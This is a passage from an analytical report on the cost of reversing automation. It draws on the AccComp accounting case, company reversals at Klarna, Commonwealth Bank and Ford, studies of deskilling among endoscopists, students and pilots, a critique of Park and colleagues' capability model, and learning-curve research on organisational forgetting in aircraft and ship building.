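AccComp's managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's IT. They moved all accounting to one general system without realising how much of the work the old program had done. The general system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets.

The program had caused Sue (a pseudonym), an accountant who had been with the firm for 15 years, to forget how to do this. It had also kept two other accountants, Amy and Mary, from learning the finer points, because they had joined the department at about the time it arrived.

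The accountants no longer knew everything the old system did, so before the change they could not tell managers which features the new one needed. The firm left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to allocate the differences between the accounting and tax records, and nobody did the allocation by hand.

Some months after the switch, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. One accountant recalled that the firm took a year to notice the cause. The 2018 paper reports that two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

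The models omit the cost of this delay, because in them people start relearning on the day the machine stops. If nobody does a step for a year because nobody knows it exists, the firm loses all of that year's work, and its staff forget a little more in the meantime. After seven years of automation, at a rate of 0.3, the cost for that step rises from 2.9 to 4.0 years of output. AccComp could at least make the missing allocations afterwards, but it had to pay outsiders to help.

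### How the firm recovered

AccComp had made one accountant, its "key user", responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to colleagues. This person disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking most of the firm's remaining expertise. The firm then hired consultants from the program's vendor, who used a spreadsheet model to trace the missing differences.

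The accountants studied tax law and the program's manual. They could still open old client records in an offline version of the program, and they worked backwards from its reports to find out how it had calculated the figures. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for future staff. The firm held workshops, sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time made attendance compulsory.

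By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. This judgement came from interviews, not tests, and neither paper says when, or whether, the accountants regained their former level. The evidence therefore barely constrains the relearning rate. With a forgetting rate of 0.3 a year and seven years of automation, an accountant who relearns at 0.3 a year would be back to 52% of full skill after two years, and one who relearns at 1 a year would be back to 88%. Both would be clearly improving, but the reversal cost could reach 3.3 years of output at the first rate and only one year at the second.

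AccComp used outside trainers and consultants, so the case does not show that the recovery window was still open after seven years. For that, the existing staff would have had to regain the skill through ordinary practice. The recovery also depended on the vendor still being in business and employing people who understood the work. In addition, the program followed fixed rules, so its old reports showed how it worked. A firm that lost its software because the vendor closed would have no such consultants, and a system that learned its behaviour from examples would be much harder to reconstruct from its reports.

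Neither paper gives a cost in money or hours. Before the change, Sue did mainly basic accounting and some fixed-asset work. Afterwards, fixed assets took up most of her time. Only part of that extra time is a reversal cost. The rest is time the work would take by hand even if she were fully skilled. To separate the two, the firm would need to know how long the same work took before 2008.

AccComp's accounting manager was frustrated by the decision but thought staff had become better at noticing when a figure looked wrong.

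### Why the loss stayed hidden

The 2023 paper explains the loss with causal loops, which are chains of effects that feed back into their own cause. People can make a burdensome task easier by working attentively, which slowly builds their skill, or by handing it to a machine, which brings relief at once. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the machine makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill erodes. The task then becomes harder to take back, and people rely on the machine even more.

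They call the attentive way of working "mindful conduction" and divide it into following the steps of the task, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. At AccComp all three declined. The program had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely used it. Amy often stopped listening in training sessions because the program already took the new rules into account. The accountants sent its reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency asked questions, Mary copied the program's suggested answers.

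A second loop involves management. The program saved time and made the business unit more efficient, so managers saw no reason to enforce training. They required only the key user to attend external courses and never tested the others.

The program hardly ever made a mistake, and the tax agency did not complain. As in Battu's model of collapsing capacity, good routine output hid what people could no longer do. A less reliable program would have required the accountants to step in now and then, and would have shown earlier that they could not. Even the explanation function may have done some harm, because the accountants felt safe knowing they could look up the reasoning if they needed it.

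This account suggests that the cost curve starts differently. In Caosun and Aral's model, the forgetting rate is fixed and a worker loses skill fastest at the beginning. If forgetting also depends on attention, and attention fades only as people come to trust the machine, skill might hold up in the first months and fall faster later. The reversal cost would start nearly flat, steepen and then level off. The causal loops contain no rates, so they don't show how long the flat part lasts. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say they could not establish when the skills eroded, because they relied on people's memories and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves.

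Disuse alone, without complacency, could explain the accountants' loss of skill, because they stopped practising and stopped paying attention at the same time. The researchers presented their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem in their own work. Their recognition makes the account more plausible but does not separate the two causes. A firm could separate them by leaving all the calculation to the program while requiring some of its accountants to check a sample of results by hand. If attention matters, these accountants should keep more skill than colleagues who only submit the reports.

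AccComp's accountants had asked from the start for automatic fixed-asset functions in the new system, but managers had refused because they thought the accountants themselves should have the knowledge. AccComp later tried again to automate the more repetitive steps. This time it spread the know-how across the team, and the team leader helped only when nobody else could solve a problem.

### Recent reversals of AI replacement

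Some companies have reversed much sooner. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service staff, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. About 15 months later, in May 2025, it was recruiting people again because its AI approach had led to "lower quality", according to Ivanova (2025), *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

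Klarna never stopped using human agents. Gizmodo reports Klarna's claim that chatbots handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within their first month, which left a third to people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* says "a few thousand" agents worked for Klarna through outside contractors at the time of the reversal. The company was testing a small group of remote workers who it hoped would eventually replace them. The contracted agents had been practising throughout, so Klarna had little skill to rebuild. It also kept using the AI. Less than two weeks after the news, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, describes the change as an adjustment to how the company uses AI.

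Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its automation-related job cuts within weeks. It introduced an AI "voice bot" for customer calls and, at the end of July 2025, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports instead that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then admitted to the trade publication Information Age that the roles had not been redundant, and let the 45 people stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

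The bank paid for overtime and a legal dispute, and it damaged trust, but it did not have to rebuild any skills because the staff were still there. The case is one example of an early reversal, when the cost of reversing is close to zero if nobody has left.

The 2026 case of Ford is less clear, because the company brought people back to improve its automation and did not remove it. Ford assembled about 350 veteran engineers to improve quality. *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) reports that many of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could make use of their knowledge. The new team now trains junior staff and has rebuilt the AI tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in the JD Power survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. The ranking compares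 Ford with its rivals and reflects everything Ford changed, so it cannot show how much the engineers contributed.

| Organisation | How long the machine had done the work | Experienced people still available | How long the return took | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AccComp | Probably 7 years | Vendor's consultants; its own key user left | Skills clearly improving after about 2 years | None |
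| Klarna | About 15 months | A few thousand outsourced agents | Not published | None |
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks after it announced the cuts | All 45 staff | Weeks | None |
| Ford | Start date not published | Some former engineers | About 3 years to assemble the team | Only the savings |

Returning to human work took longer where the automation had lasted longer, but the cases also differed in the kind of work. Many people can answer customer calls after some training, and contractors supply them in large numbers, whereas few people know the details of Finnish depreciation rules. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of duration from that of skill scarcity.

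Rehiring costs also depend on whom a company hires. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regretting AI job cuts. Forrester expects companies to reverse half of those cuts quietly, with offshore staff or at lower wages. By contrast, about half of the respondents in the SHL survey whom employers had replaced with AI and then asked back wanted a substantial rise. Former staff need little relearning, but newcomers must learn the whole job, so hiring newcomers at lower wages may not make the reversal cheaper, especially if nobody has written down how the work is done. Brooks Holtom, a management professor quoted by Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, thinks that organisations spend too little time working out where people add value to a process.

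### Why the cheap reversals are easier to find

These cases do not include companies that could not afford to go back. A company usually reverses automation only if it expects to gain more than the reversal costs, so the known cases will tend to be those with low reversal costs.

Suppose every firm would gain €3 million, before costs, by returning a process to people. After one year of automation, the cost of doing so ranges evenly across firms from zero to €2 million, so all of them go back, at an average cost of €1 million. After seven years, the cost ranges evenly from €1 million to €5 million. Only the half with costs below €3 million go back, at an average of €2 million, while the average for all firms is €3 million. Someone who studied only the reversals would conclude that the average cost had doubled, when it had tripled.

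AccComp suffers less from this bias than the other cases. Its managers removed the program without estimating the cost of relearning, so they did not choose to reverse because that cost was low. In that respect the case resembles a forced withdrawal, such as one caused by a ban or a vendor's collapse. Some bias remains, because AccComp survived the disruption and gave researchers access. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues expect many organisations to refuse such access because skill loss would damage their reputation, and a firm that had never recovered would have the strongest reason to refuse.

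Surveys do not distinguish employers who were satisfied with their automation from those who could no longer rebuild their teams. Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common reversals are, partly because companies do not always announce them. Even the share of replaced workers who were asked back is unclear. According to the headline of Hong (2026), in *AI rebounding*, nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI are being asked back, which would mean that employers had not asked about four in five to return. According to SmarterArticles, 19.1% of all the American respondents in the same SHL survey had been replaced and later asked back. On that reading, the figure does not show how many replaced workers were not asked back.

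A better study would follow firms that use the same software, whether or not they later drop it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues propose comparing similar organisations that have dropped the software with ones that have kept it. If researchers also tested how well staff in both groups work unaided, they could estimate the reversal cost for firms that never go back. Firms that do go back could record the hours their staff spend relearning, the fees they pay consultants, and the date the work returns to its former quality, figures that are missing from every case here.

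## Endoscopists, students and pilots: measured rates of skill loss

AccComp never tested its accountants without the program, so nobody knows how quickly they lost their skill or regained it. To estimate a forgetting rate, researchers need to know how well people worked unaided before automation was introduced and at a known time afterwards. Studies of doctors, students and pilots come closer to providing this than any company record, though few of them followed people after the automation was removed.

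### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on some days and off others, so doctors still examined some patients without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to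 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall in detection may have causes other than lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubts that such experienced people could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and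 longer-term trends as possible explanations.

The examinations with AI give some support to these doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If only unaided skill had changed, doctors in the Polish centres should have found more adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was fewer than before, although the difference could be due to chance. Something else may have lowered detection in every examination, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even with the software on. Detection also fell most in the centres with the highest initial rates, which often happens by chance when a first measurement is unusually high.

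If lost skill caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors forgot quickly. They used AI in 53% of their examinations in the second period. With that share of the work automated, losing 21% of detection in twelve weeks implies a forgetting rate of about 2.2 a year under Caosun and Aral's law, seven times their illustrative 0.3. If the doctors relearned at the same rate, they would lose about five weeks' worth of normal detection in total after the AI was switched off. If they relearned at 0.3 a year, they would lose more than eight months' worth. If the fall came from a change of habit instead, the loss would probably be smaller than either, because a doctor can decide to look more carefully.

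### After the AI is switched off

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of their 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

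| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to raise detection in both groups and the gain to last after the AI was removed. Only the less experienced doctors improved while using it. After its removal, their detection rate did not differ reliably from their initial rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

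The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish ones, and they show no clear loss. But the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be proportionally almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the six did worse after the AI than before, and three did better.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial cannot confirm this because it never tested the doctors without AI during the AI phase, so the doctors may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any.

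Even so, the experienced group probably lost less skill than the Polish doctors or relearned faster than 0.3 a year. Their average examination after the AI was removed came about four months after their average examination with it, so they had perhaps two months of unaided practice by then. If they had lost a fifth of their detection, as the Polish doctors did, and relearned at 0.3 a year, they would still have been about 20% below their old level, which is just outside the interval. A trial that kept some unaided days during the AI phase, as in Poland, and continued after removal, as in Norway, could measure the rates of both loss and relearning.

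Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies in Japan for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in unaided detection. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over so long a period, which could hide a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, notes that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. That would be a good reason to return to unaided work, but it does not show how hard it would be to return.

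### Skills that people never built

In a field experiment in high-school mathematics, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, these students solved more problems while they had the tutor, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used it. Park and colleagues put the gap at 17% after four 90-minute sessions. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* reports that a version of the tutor that gave hints without direct answers largely avoided the harm.

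*Managing the Human Fallback* reports that in Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

Both experiments measured skill that people never acquired, rather than skill they forgot. The students and programmers were learning something new, and were compared with people who learned it without AI. An employer that returned a process to such people would have to teach them the work for the first time, as with the juniors in Catrinescu's model. The guarded tutor prevented a shortfall, but this does not show that students can recover from one.

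### Pilots and cancer specialists

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors. Park and colleagues report that pilots typically fly by hand for 5 to 15 minutes per flight. Citing Casner and Schooler (2014), they also report that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator, meaning they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. By this account, the pilots' hand-flying held up well while the thinking that the automation had taken over got worse. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since pilots still use the controls on every flight but rarely navigate without the computer.

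The evidence on hand-flying is less settled than this suggests. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), one of the two papers that Park and colleagues cite for it, is about automation eroding pilots' fine-motor flying skills, according to its subtitle. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying when workload is low. Such practice should help pilots keep control of the aircraft, but if they mainly lose the ability to work out where they are, they also need to practise without the navigation display.

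*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital group after it introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but some dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, began to consider fewer alternatives. One who normally drew up three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version.

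At first the staff described only a vague unease, but after about six months they began to report specific problems. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower at planning by hand. In a workshop, a couple of them completed a plan without the AI, but it took them longer than it used to.

This sequence fits Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' argument about accountants, that attention fades first and skill later. But the evidence is mostly self-reported, and people may notice a loss only some time after it begins. Nobody had timed the dosimetrists' manual planning before the AI arrived, so the study gives no forgetting rate. The researchers also changed the system during the year, at the clinicians' request, to show what colleagues had decided in earlier cases and why. Several participants said this helped them keep their skills.

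One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the AI disappeared. Faster planning allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so part of that difficulty may come from a larger caseload. The reversal cost does not include keeping up with the extra patients.

### One equation for four settings

Park and colleagues try to describe several of these cases with a single equation. Capability H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

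dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which requires both practice and some existing capability. The small number ε allows people to start learning again even from zero. The second is forgetting, at a rate β for fully delegated work. (α and β do not mean what they mean in Caosun and Aral's production equation.)

To estimate β, Park and colleagues ignore the learning term and assume that capability decays exponentially. Each rate is then −ln(1 − loss)/time. The last column gives the corresponding half-life under full delegation.

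| Setting | Loss | Time | Forgetting rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an AI tutor | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
| Endoscopists | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 35 weeks |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 a month | 5.8 years |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

Park and colleagues say that the rates of skill loss differ by a factor of about 25 and that this reflects real differences between skills. But that factor compares the endoscopists' rate of 0.047 per session with the pilots' rate of 0.002 per month. The endoscopists' monthly rate is 0.087, about 43 times the pilots'.

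The four losses are similar, between 17% and 38%, while the times range from four sessions to twenty years. Dividing similar losses by such different times produces fast rates in short studies and slow rates in long ones, so the pattern could come from the length of the studies rather than from the skills. A curve that reaches a 21% loss after twelve weeks and then levels off at 34% would also come within four percentage points of the losses for drivers and pilots. Skill might level off like this if people keep doing part of the work themselves.

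With one measurement per setting, nobody can tell an early loss that levels off from a steady decline, and the two lead to quite different reversal costs. If pilots lose skill with a half-life of 29 years, each extra year of automation makes reversal more expensive throughout their careers. If they lost 38% in the first year or two and nothing since, retraining them now would cost no more than it would have eighteen years earlier.

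The individual figures are weak too. For endoscopists, the confidence interval on the fall in detection gives a half-life anywhere from 18 weeks to 2.8 years. The 22.4% detection rate is an average over the whole second period, so the doctors' typical exposure to AI was probably eight or nine weeks, not twelve. That alone would shorten the half-life from 35 weeks to about 25. The doctors also used AI in only about half of their examinations, so full delegation should have caused an even faster loss.

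The figure for satellite navigation comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who found a correlation of −0.68 between its use and change in spatial memory over three years. The correlation measures how consistently heavier users lost more, not how much they lost. Park and colleagues call it consistent with a decline of about 30% but do not explain how they derived that percentage.

For the pilots, they treat the share who failed a test as the share of skill that the average pilot had lost. They argue that this works if nearly everyone could pass before, but the two shares can differ even then. Suppose that the pass mark is 70, that pilots originally averaged 90, and that individual scores typically differ from the average by about 10 points. Nearly 98% pass. If the average falls to 73, 38% fail, although the average pilot has lost only 19% of their score. A 19% loss would give a half-life of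 about 66 years instead of 29.

None of the four rates includes the effect of people leaving, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast a whole organisation loses skills. Production records from aircraft factories and shipyards measure that more directly.

### What the equation implies for reversal cost

Park and colleagues do not calculate a reversal cost, but it follows from their equation if unaided output is proportional to H. Suppose that people delegate everything for a time T, so that capability falls to e^(−βT), and then the AI is gone. While they relearn, they lose output at a rate of 1 − H and regain skill at a rate of α(H + ε)(1 − H). Each unit of skill regained therefore costs 1/[α(H + ε)], and adding this up from e^(−βT) to 1 gives

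R(T) = (1/α) · ln[(1 + ε)/(e^(−βT) + ε)]

The simulations use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03 per time step. Park and colleagues consider ε = 0.01 for an institution that has lost its skills and ε = 0.25 for individuals, who remember some of what they knew.

| Duration of automation (steps) | Cost with ε = 0.01 | Cost with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 19.4 |
| 100 | 56.5 | 28.6 |
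| 200 | 87.9 | 32.0 |
| Ceiling | 92.3 | 32.2 |

With little residual skill, the reversal cost rises almost linearly, by about 0.6 steps' worth of output for each step of automation, and flattens only when hardly any capability is left. Unlike in Caosun and Aral's model or Battu's, the slope stays close to β/α, the ratio of forgetting to learning, for a long time, so a budget window depends on that ratio. The four calibrations don't estimate it because they leave out α.

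In Park and colleagues' equation, the forgetting term is zero once people stop delegating, so capability can recover from any starting point. If a time step is a month, ten years of full delegation reduce capability to about 3%, and nine years of practice bring it back to 90%. If a time step is a year, capability falls only to 74% and returns to 90% in about 23 years. The equation therefore does not support their claims that the loss is practically irreversible and that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation.

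The paper's estimates of recovery time also conflict. The supplement puts the time to get from zero to half of full capability at about 2,000 steps, while the main text gives 77.8 steps for recovery at the same ε. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps. Even if learning stayed at its initial rate, reaching half would take only 1,000 steps, and in the equation learning speeds up as people regain capability.

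### The threshold near an AI capability of 0.85

The threshold in the paper concerns how good the AI is, not how long people have used it. A second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how quickly they do so. They also delegate more when others delegate, and δ sets the strength of that effect. As they delegate, they lose skill, which makes the AI look even better.

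Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at 50 values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call the steepest part of this fall, near K = 0.85, the critical threshold. When they varied the other parameters, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

The threshold probably depends on the simulation's starting conditions, in which people have a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their tasks. An AI rated 0.85 is therefore better than most of them from the start. Park and colleagues show that full capability without delegation is stable for any K below 1. With their values of γ and δ, a fully skilled population facing an AI of 0.85 would go back to doing its own work as long as it delegated less than 15% of its tasks. The same AI could therefore erode the skills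 of a team of average workers without harming a team of experts.

Park and colleagues place real systems on the scale by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by expert scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Test scores are a doubtful guide to whether people delegate their actual work, and Park and colleagues accept that the scores may overstate real competence. They also call the threshold a hypothesis, because the evidence so far concerns rates of loss, not sudden collapse.

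### School scores in 15 countries

Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people with internet access in each country as a proxy for the share of work that pupils delegated. With the same three parameters for all countries, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Its Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, is 521, compared with 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay (lower is better).

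The comparison probably favors the equation unfairly. The equation needs a starting value for each country, which its three shared parameters cannot supply, but its score includes no penalty for those values. The exponential model is penalized for its 15 starting levels. If the same penalty applied to the equation, its score would rise by about 69 points and it would rank last. The 94.6% is also less impressive than it sounds. Countries differ from one another far more than each has changed since 2003, so a forecast that every country keeps its first score would probably do well too.

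Internet access is a poor measure of delegation, because a country can have 97% of its people online without its pupils delegating 97% of their mathematics. The average score in the OECD countries fell by 5.6% over the period, but curriculum reforms, migration and the pandemic may all have contributed, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause. They estimate β at 0.004, so if a step is a year, mathematical skill would take about 173 years to halve under full delegation. The scores therefore provide little evidence of the rapid loss described in the rest of the paper.

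### How much practice is enough

At an AI capability of 0.9, people in the simulation end with an average capability of 0.159. If a rule makes them do 20% of their tasks without AI, they end at 0.305, or 92% higher. That is still less than a third of full capability and well below the 0.8 at which they started, although Park and colleagues conclude that modest amounts of practice preserve most human capability. The average passes one half only when practice reaches 40%, at 0.528.

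AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to work unaided. Average capability settles at 0.127 when the AI never fails and at 0.346 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Both averages may mask large differences between people. Park and colleagues note that some simulated people adopt little AI and keep high capability, which raises the average.

The equation shows what decides how much practice an organisation needs. If D stays fixed and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles at

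H = 1 − (β/α) · D/(1 − D)

and at close to zero when this is negative. With the rates used in the simulations, people who delegate half their work keep 40% of their capability, and people who delegate more than 62.5% end up with almost none. One day of practice in five would then not be enough for a team that delegated everything on the other four. If people learned six times as fast, the same day would hold capability at 60%. A manager who wants to set a practice rule therefore needs to measure how fast staff learn as well as how fast they forget.

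### How fast people relearn

Relearning something is usually faster than learning it for the first time, even for a person who can no longer recall it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this time saved as "savings" in 1885. Park and colleagues cite his work and Bahrick's (1984) study of how well people remembered Spanish up to fifty years after learning it at school to argue that individuals keep more residual skill than institutions.

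In their equation, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the highest possible reversal cost by about two-thirds, from 92.3 to 32.2. This makes savings one of the most valuable things to measure, but there is little evidence on working professionals. Schildt and colleagues observed fast relearning of a skill that students had learned in a day. The Norwegian endoscopists had used AI for months rather than years, and kept practising the rest of the procedure.

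Better teaching might speed up relearning, and AI could provide some of that teaching. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ reliably from the gains from help written by human tutors. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the most motivated students may have been the most likely to use the tutor.

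These studies concern people learning something for the first time. Someone returning to a task after ten years may mainly need practice on real cases, which an explanation cannot replace. Or they may need only a reminder, and then a tutor would save little. An employer could test whether a tutor helps by withdrawing the AI from a group of staff and giving a randomly chosen half an AI tutor while they relearn. Bastani's experiment suggests that the tutor should give hints, not answers.

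Faster relearning would lower the maximum reversal cost, and it can let people who copy one another give up AI. But an AI tutor is available only to organisations that can still use AI for training after they stop using it for the work. An organisation that stopped because of poor quality or high prices could probably do that, while one whose vendor had closed might lose the tutor too.

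## Aircraft and ship building: how fast an organisation forgets

Economists use the term organisational forgetting for the experience an organisation loses when people leave or those who stay get out of practice. Factory records are useful for studying it because they show how many hours of labour each aircraft or ship took, regardless of who did the work.

### The learning curve with forgetting

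In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to a rule of thumb: each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. In symbols,

labour per unit = A·K^(−b)

K is experience, counted in units produced, A is the labour the first unit took, and b sets how fast labour per unit falls as K grows. With b = 0.32, doubling K multiplies labour per unit by 0.80, which is Wright's rule.

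In the traditional version, K is everything the factory has ever made, so it can only grow. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), who studied American shipbuilding in the Second World War, let it fade:

K(t) = δK(t − 1) + output

Here t counts months, and δ is the monthly retention rate, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. With δ = 0.95, a factory that makes five units a month levels off at 100 units of experience. At that point it gains and loses five units of experience each month, and labour per unit stops falling.

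Forgetting is therefore hard to detect in a factory with steady output, because labour per unit falls and then flattens much as it would under ordinary learning. Learning and forgetting can be distinguished only when output rises and falls.

### Lockheed's TriStar

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses labour records that Lockheed provided for its L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of these aircraft between 1970 and 1984, and the records are complete for 238 of them. The market was volatile, and output ranged from four to 42 aircraft a year.

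By the 112th aircraft, labour per aircraft had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took, and it then rose again. The traditional learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but cannot produce the rise. When Benkard allowed for experience to fade in the model, the unexplained variation fell by about four-fifths. The estimated retention rate was 0.952 a month, so about 5% of accumulated experience was lost each month.

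Part of the rise occurred because Lockheed introduced a shorter version, the L-1011-500, in 1978, and its workers had to learn new tasks. Benkard estimates that building one version gave them about 70% of the experience they needed for the other, so the first -500 took about 25% more labour than a standard TriStar would have. Allowing for this raises the estimated monthly retention rate to 0.960, which means that 61% of the experience survives after a year instead of 55%.

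Turnover probably explains much of the remaining loss. Under the company's contract with the machinists' union, senior workers could take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs, and the company had to fill openings from within where it could. One vacancy could shift as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard's data cover only the whole firm, so they cannot separate this effect from individual forgetting.

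Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that estimates of forgetting like Benkard's are too high because they omit other causes of rising cost. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how they tested this with cost data for the MD-80 airliner, made by McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists. They accounted for parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, which were sometimes repaired with parts taken from unfinished ones. These factors tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any allowance for forgetting. For the TriStar they had no data on parts and used a substitute measure, but still found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had.

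They also point out that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than the parts shortages, because a small, brief rise fits both accounts. At Benkard's rates, three months without any production would raise labour per aircraft by only 8%, and supervisors kept the lines going during strikes, so the rise should be smaller still.

### Wartime ships

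American yards built Liberty ships, a type of cargo ship, in large numbers during the Second World War. Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, reports that Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. At those rates, 3% to 14% would remain after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. In summarising the work, Thompson writes that the rate "may well be zero".

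One reason for the gap is that the newer data let Thompson control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard needs more hours when it switches to an unfamiliar ship, and if an equation doesn't distinguish between ships, those extra hours can look like lost experience, as with the TriStar's new version.

Investment may be another. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, an earlier paper on the same yards, Thompson (2001) found that the estimated rate of learning changed once he included data on capital. Leaving out capital could also exaggerate forgetting. If a yard installs better equipment while it is building fast, its recent ships take fewer hours. If the equation omits equipment, recent output would appear to explain the drop in hours and older output would get less weight, which is the same as a low δ.

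Thompson also found that some of the yards' productivity gains came from letting quality fall. Judged by hours per unit alone, a return to human work can therefore look complete before it is.

### People who leave and people who forget

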